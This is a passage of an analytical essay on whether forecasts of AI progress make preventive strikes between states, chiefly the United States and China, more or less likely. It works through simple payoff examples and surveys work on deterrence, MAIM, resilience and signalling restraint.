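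Anthropic's experience suggests that a written threshold doesn't prevent disagreement about whether it has been crossed. Its policy defines "dramatic acceleration" roughly as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document said the overall factor was plausibly above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. By November, Anthropic said it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, read the published findings as showing that the company had already crossed it.

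METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. The people arguing over this were assessing one company against a threshold it had set itself, and some of them had seen its internal data. A foreign government trying to date the same step would have to choose its own definition and work from less evidence.

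In the earlier examples, the state could always see whether the window was still open. If it can't, it may strike too late and suffer both the loss from the strike and the loss from the rival's rise. Suppose it is sure that the rise is real. A strike then has an expected loss of 40, plus 100 times the chance that the window has already closed, while doing nothing has a loss of 100. The strike is worthwhile only if the chance that the window is still open is above 40 per cent. If the rise has only an even chance of being real, that threshold goes up to 80 per cent.

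This limits how long a state can keep the option of striking. If the window for a strike is equally likely to close at any time over 48 months and nobody can see it close, a state that is sure of the rise should give up on a strike after about 29 months.

### Where forecasts are improving

Short-range forecasts of capability are probably getting better, partly because AI now helps to make them. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In a tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. Satellite images have also made large computing sites easier to count.

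Estimating how AI will affect power requires conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will follow if some event happens. Alexander lists these among the challenges that remain. For example, a state might want to know how far its chance of winning a war would fall if its rival built superintelligence, but there is no past case against which to check the answer.

The closing date is probably becoming harder to forecast precisely, because more model weights are public each year and Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-center capacity that large Chinese companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029. Long-range dates could also become less precise if AI keeps speeding up research, because small errors in estimating the pace would compound.

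## Whether AI forecasts would bring on a strike or hold it back

No state is known to have attacked a rival to stop it from developing AI, so writers on the question argue from theory, nuclear history and simulated crises. According to a paper summarized in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

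### Stakes and speed

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out four variables that affect the danger of preventive war: the power shift a state expects, how well a preventive measure would work, what losses it would bring, and how sure the state is of a later conflict with its rival. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war.

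In the earlier examples, the expected shift determines the loss L, and C is the cost of a strike. The other two variables determine how much of L a strike would prevent. Better forecasts of AI progress mainly improve the estimate of the expected shift, so even a perfect forecast would leave much of the decision unsettled.

Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. They think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a lagging state may feel it has time to catch up.

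They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this finding. The only state with AGI can have a motive to attack because it is a declining state, in the sense that its advantage will shrink when a rival gets AGI too.

The two-period model shows why the leader may be more willing to fight than the laggard. Suppose a monopoly on AGI gives a state a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, which will fall to 50 per cent when its rival catches up. A state about to lose the race has a 50 per cent chance now, which will fall to 10 per cent once its rival has AGI. Both chances fall by 40 points. If war costs each side 0.1, fighting now is worth 1.7 to the monopolist and peace is worth at most 1.6, so it fights. Fighting is worth only 0.9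 to the laggard, because it has an even chance of losing what it still has, while peace can be worth 1.2.

But this assumes that the two periods count equally. If AGI would give its owner a lead for decades, the second period should count for much more. With the same odds and costs, the monopolist fights if the second period is worth more than 0.75 times the first, and the laggard fights if it is worth more than 1.75 times. A laggard that expects to stay behind permanently may therefore attack too, which fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on durable first-mover advantages.

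A monopolist also has better evidence, since it knows from its own systems what AGI can do, while the laggard has to guess. This gives the hypothesis weak support. The state with the more precise forecast is more likely to attack, but it is also in the best position to win, which could explain the attack instead.

There are two reasons to doubt that a monopolist would attack. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. An AGI monopoly might also be very short. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach AI milestones close together, and expect a state that is temporarily ahead to be unsure how large its lead is or how long it will last. They think this uncertainty makes dramatic action less attractive.

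Leaders who understand what is at stake with powerful AI can prepare for it, but they also have more reason to attack, which creates a problem for their advisers. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world, or to say little and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. A leader who expects to lose 30 from a rival's AGI won't launch a strike that would mean losing 40, even if AGI is certain. If advisers convince the same leader that the loss from AGI would be 100, a strike becomes worthwhile whenever the chance of the rival's rise is above 40 per cent, even if the forecast of that rise hasn't changed.

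Karl Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential to a nervous rival. He admits that governments have little control over this, because AI companies shape opinion more and have a strong incentive to impress investors. Saying little is also risky. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but may also underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Leaders who first take it seriously during a crisis would also have no time to hedge.

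Clark's dilemma is probably less severe than it looks, because advisers can tell leaders about the limits of a strike as well as the power of AI. If a strike would gain only a year, leaders who know this have less reason to order one, however much they fear AGI.

### What it would cost to strike a nuclear power

The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Fearon's chapter in the RAND volume argues that AGI would not change how these weapons affect war. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a small and poor country can be safe from invasion. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. On this view, AGI could make a country much richer and its army much better without enabling it to conquer a nuclear rival.

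Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. A state that lost the AI race would be weaker in a conventional war, but it could still compete in a nuclear confrontation by accepting more risk.

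If Fearon is right, the loss from a rival's AGI is smaller than many people fear and the cost of a strike is larger. Both raise the threshold C/L. He also guesses that AI will favor defenders in conventional war, because better surveillance and targeting do the most harm to troops who have to cross open ground. In 1914, the belief that war favored attackers made Russia's growing army look far more dangerous to Germany than it was.

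Numbers make it easier to assess Mueller's reply that a false belief could be enough to cause an attack. Suppose a state would lose 50 from a rival's AGI if the state's nuclear deterrent still worked and 500 if it didn't. It would lose 40 by striking, as before, but a strike now also brings some chance of a nuclear war, in which it would lose 500. The table shows how likely the rival's rise must be before a strike is worthwhile.

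| Chance that AGI would defeat the deterrent | 5% risk of nuclear war from a strike | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Never | Never |
| 10% | 68% | 95% | Never |
| 20% | 46% | 64% | Never |
| 50% | 24% | 33% | 51% |

A state that fully accepts Fearon's argument never strikes in this example. But if it thinks there is a one in five chance that he is wrong, and puts the risk of nuclear war at 10 per cent, it strikes once it believes its rival's rise is more than 64 per cent likely. Mueller's concern is therefore reasonable, although by the same arithmetic a fearful state can still hold back if it takes the risk of retaliation seriously enough.

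Better forecasts of AI progress would do little to settle either of these probabilities. Nobody could test a disarming nuclear strike in advance, so a nervous rival can never see proof that one would fail.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and it is unclear whether a strike would eliminate the rival's AI programme. They still think a state might run the risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid improvement as AI systems build better ones.

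This is close to the hypothesis, since a vague danger suddenly becomes definite. However, a very fast explosion leaves the least time to act on the evidence, even though that evidence is the strongest. Suppose a state puts the chance of such a rise at 30 per cent, too low to justify a strike, and waits for proof. If it has only a 10 per cent chance of getting the proof while a strike can still work, it strikes 3 per cent of the time. If the explosion is slower and that chance is 90 per cent, it strikes 27 per cent of the time.

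China might also prefer to let the United States go first. Mueller suggests that its leaders could follow closely, copy American advances and expect to make better use of them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. A strike would then destroy work that China hoped to exploit, so waiting would benefit China even if it expected the United States to reach AGI first.

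According to Mueller, smaller attacks are harder to deter than open war, especially if the attacker expects to remain hidden. But an operation small enough to hide may achieve little. Suppose sabotage brings the attacker a loss of 5 but prevents a loss of 10 by delaying the rival's rise, if that rise is real. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the rise is more than 50 per cent likely, compared with 64 per cent for an open attack. But a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, with a loss of 500, would double the expected loss from sabotage to 10, so it would gain the attacker nothing even if the rise were certain.

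AI might cause some wars that have little to do with long-range forecasts. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would worsen tensions over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. If such a crisis led to war, the first attack might be pre-emptive.

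### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the fear of a strike can help keep the peace. Its reasoning is that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and since every state knows this, none should try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

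Delaney separates the proposal's claim that states are already in this situation from its claim that they should try to make it more stable. Delaney also breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader. China must expect American AI to leave it powerless, China must be willing to act on that belief, and the United States must back down. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, deterrence works only 34 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases, China acts on its threat but the United States doesn't back down, and the two end up in the conflict the threat was supposed to prevent.

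The proposal relies on the same logic as the earlier result, in which a rival did not arm because it expected to be detected and attacked. Suppose a successful bid for dominance would gain the leading state 60, while a sabotaged bid would leave it 30 worse off. The leader holds back only if the chance of sabotage is above two thirds. If its rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the bid, the same chance of then deciding to act, and the same chance of acting in time, the chance of sabotage is 51 per cent and the leader goes ahead. Each of the three chances would have to rise to about 87 per cent to deter it.

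Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that countries could deter each other's AI development by threatening preventive strikes. He first criticized the proposal in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and returns to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

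The lack of a threshold need not ruin deterrence by itself. Mueller notes that an explicit red line can make a threat more credible but lets an opponent approach the line safely, while a less precise threat may keep the opponent further away. Suppose a leading state gains 1 from each step towards dominance and loses all its gains if its rival attacks. If it knows that the attack will come at step 100, it stops at 99. If the attack is equally likely to come at any point between steps 60 and 140, it does best to stop at 70. This keeps it much further from dominance but leaves a one in eight chance of an attack. If it would also lose a further 40 in an attack, it stops at 60 and runs no risk.

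So a vague line can deter more strongly than a clear one, but if the penalty is too small, a vague line can also lead to attacks that a clear one would have avoided. The example assumes that the threatening state knows where its own line is and can see when the leader crosses it, but Mazarr argues that both assumptions may be wrong. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats AI competition as five distinct races, which makes a single line even harder to draw. For example, a state could be ahead in the most advanced models but behind in putting AI to use.

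Brundage's chapter recommends that countries agree on safety and security standards and threaten force only in extreme cases, where a project breaks those standards and poses a clear and imminent danger. An agreed standard would help by giving both sides the same limit. But the dispute over Anthropic's threshold suggests that two hostile governments would struggle to agree on when a project had broken the standard.

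Mazarr's most serious objection is that the threat fails when the rival needs it most, because a leading state that reaches superintelligence before the rival attacks can block the attack. A rival that understood this would want to attack early, while its evidence was still poor. In the earlier examples, a state that doesn't know its deadline and gains little by waiting also wants to attack early.

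Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also expects sabotage, but because cooperation fails. Root models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides sabotage each other instead. In the simplest version of the model, each side chooses only once, so neither can gain by waiting for news.

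Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and powerful weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can usually reward restraint. Suppose each side gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperation can last if a single betrayal would end it and the chance of another round is at least one half. A breakthrough that ended the contest could easily bring that chance below one half.

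A precise date makes cooperation even harder in this kind of game. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has any reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. So if two perfectly rational states knew exactly when AGI would end their contest, they would sabotage each other immediately. This supports the claim that precise forecasts are dangerous but contradicts the claim that the strike comes just before the opportunity ends.

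Root's final version adds dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or loss of control, and these can make cooperation possible. A companion RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to AGI*, finds that incentives favor acceleration until the risks are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows them and knows that the other does too.

The earlier payoffs show why knowing the risks privately may not be enough to prevent a race. Suppose a disaster would lower each side's payoff by 30, and has a 10 per cent chance of happening if one side races and a 12 per cent chance if both do. If the rival cooperates, racing now brings 2 and cooperating brings 3. If the rival races, racing brings −2.6 and holding back brings −3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it has enough reason to think the other will too. A shared forecast of disaster can thus restrain both states, but a shared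 forecast that one of them will win gives the other a reason to strike.

### Whether clarity makes a strike less likely

Kreps argues that the greatest danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do, what they want or what they would tolerate, and so assume the worst. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On this view, faster progress would be safer if governments could see it.

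Shortening a dangerous period reduces the total risk if the risk in each year stays the same. With a 2 per cent chance of war each year, the total risk is 33 per cent over 20 years but only 10 per cent over five. But if racing through the period raised the yearly risk to about 8 per cent, the benefit would disappear. Brundage thinks speed does increase the danger, because companies and countries in a race neglect safety and security.

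Powell's rule gives another reason for doubt. In the two-period example, a rise of 30 points in one period would rule out a peaceful bargain, while two rises of 15 points might not. Faster progress packs the power shift into fewer periods, so it can lead to war even if both sides are fully informed. Krainin showed that a slow shift can also lead to war, but it gives the two sides more chances to adjust their bargain.

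Kreps's argument is strongest when it concerns clarity about what a rival can do now. If a state can see that its rival has no secret breakthrough, it has less reason to strike on suspicion. But in the earlier model of hidden arming, better detection prevented few wars until it was good enough to deter arming. AI development may be especially hard to deter this way, because its civilian benefits are so large that a state might continue even if it knew that its rival was watching and would attack.

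A declining state can, however, decide to fight because it clearly sees defeat coming. Japan's leaders in 1941 could see their oil running out, and they went to war rather than wait. If transparent AI development showed that a rival was about to gain a permanent and decisive advantage, it would remove doubt that might have kept a state from striking.

Clarity about the present is also hard to separate from clarity about the future, because a state can use successive measurements of a rival's progress to forecast when the rival will catch up. Suppose a rival was 12 months behind a year ago and is six months behind now. If the trend continues, it will catch up in another year. But if each measurement could be wrong by three months, the rival could catch up in three months or never. With better measurements, a worried state would know that it had most of a year for diplomacy, but it would also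 know when that time would run out.

Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and leading companies can follow test results and the scale of training even if designs stay secret. She acknowledges a dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore study the same published results, reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and each think it would win a war.

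AGI might eventually help to resolve such disagreements. Kreps imagines systems that simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions, so that rivals come to expect similar consequences from the same action. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably predict whether a particular war will happen or escalate, because he argues that such events depend on too many hidden interactions and there are no real tests to learn from. If he is right, AI could make forecasts of its own progress much more precise while forecasts of war remained vague. That vagueness might restrain a state that fears losing a war, although it did not restrain Japan.

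One set of experiments gives Kreps's argument little support. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that the think tank ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS randomly varied what the players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security system. Differences in AI capability had no observable effect on their strategy. However, the games are several years old, and they concerned the use of AI in a crisis between nuclear powers, not the prospect that one power would soon become dominant. Experienced players might react very differently to evidence of an intelligence explosion.

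### Resilience

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that doesn't depend on knowing when AGI will arrive. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

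In this strategy, resilience reduces China's reason to strike, and countermeasures reduce the United States' reason. Resilience makes an attack on the United States less useful. With the earlier losses of 40 from a strike and 100 from a rival's rise, halving a Chinese strike's chance of working raises China's threshold for a strike from 40 to 80 per cent. Countermeasures reduce what the United States would lose from a Chinese rise. If they cut that loss from 100 to 60, the US threshold goes up from 40 to 67 per cent. If both countries did both, an attacker would lose 40 from a strike and avoid a loss of only 30 on average, so neither would have a reason to attack even if it was certain the other would rise.

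Protective measures are attractive when forecasts are poor, because they can work whether the rise comes in 2027 or in 2040. Burdette and Demelash, whom Clark quotes, recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers if AGI depends on very large computing sites. But Mueller warns that a state has to pay for most protection in advance. Private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient, and a rival can look for whatever remains exposed. The transition could also be dangerous, since a rival that sees its opportunity disappearing may strike before the work is finished.

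Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, because a threat of sabotage works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Mueller mentions deliberate vulnerability as one possible way to reassure a rival, but a state can't leave its AI exposed for that purpose while also making it as hard as possible to attack. Resilience seems the safer choice if Mazarr is right that the threat of sabotage lacks credibility, although it leaves the weaker state with less protection against the leader's ambitions. Mazarr prefers a combination of resilience, mutual restraint and assurances.

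### Restraint

A leading state could also try to show that it won't abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the signalling model mentioned near the beginning, explains when this can work. Suppose China thinks there is an even chance that the United States would use AGI aggressively, in which case China would lose 100. China would lose 40 by striking, so it strikes. Now suppose the United States can accept limits on its AI. A restrained United States would lose only 10 from these limits, but an aggressive one would lose 50, because they would prevent the domination it wants. Either type would lose 40 from a strike.

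A restrained United States accepts the limits, while an aggressive one would rather face the strike than accept them. China can therefore tell them apart and attacks only if the United States refuses. But if the limits lowered an aggressive state's payoff by only 30, it would accept them as well. China could then learn nothing about American intentions from acceptance, and it would still strike unless the limits themselves made it safer. Likewise, statements of peaceful intent are of little use because an aggressive state can make them too.

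Even an honest and costly signal can be missed or misread. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was showing restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Mueller warns that foreign governments tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. If China overlooked or misread the signal 30 per cent of the time in the example, it would attack a restrained United States in 15 per cent of all cases. Attacking would be sensible given what China saw, because 77 per cent of the states that appeared to send no signal would be aggressive.

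Binding limits would be more reliable than signals, and in Chadefaux's model two fully informed states that can negotiate over their strength never fight. But limits on AI would be hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike and so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's industrial and military secrets to check for violations. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" with common standards, such as separate hardware or markers for military systems, so that outsiders can tell military systems from civilian ones. This could make military progress easier to see, but it would not limit the general AI research that might cause the largest power shift.

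Some analysts oppose limits altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. That premise gives a state good reason not to fall behind, but it also gives China good reason to fear a fast American rise. Opponents of limits therefore need some other way to make that rise tolerable to China.

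The two governments are talking about AI for now. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it was one of the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. Talks can't make a promise of future restraint binding, but each side could use them to explain in advance what a measure would mean. In the signalling example, cutting the chance of a misreading from 30 to 10 per cent would reduce mistaken attacks from 15 to 5 per cent of all cases, even if China's forecast of American power stayed the same.
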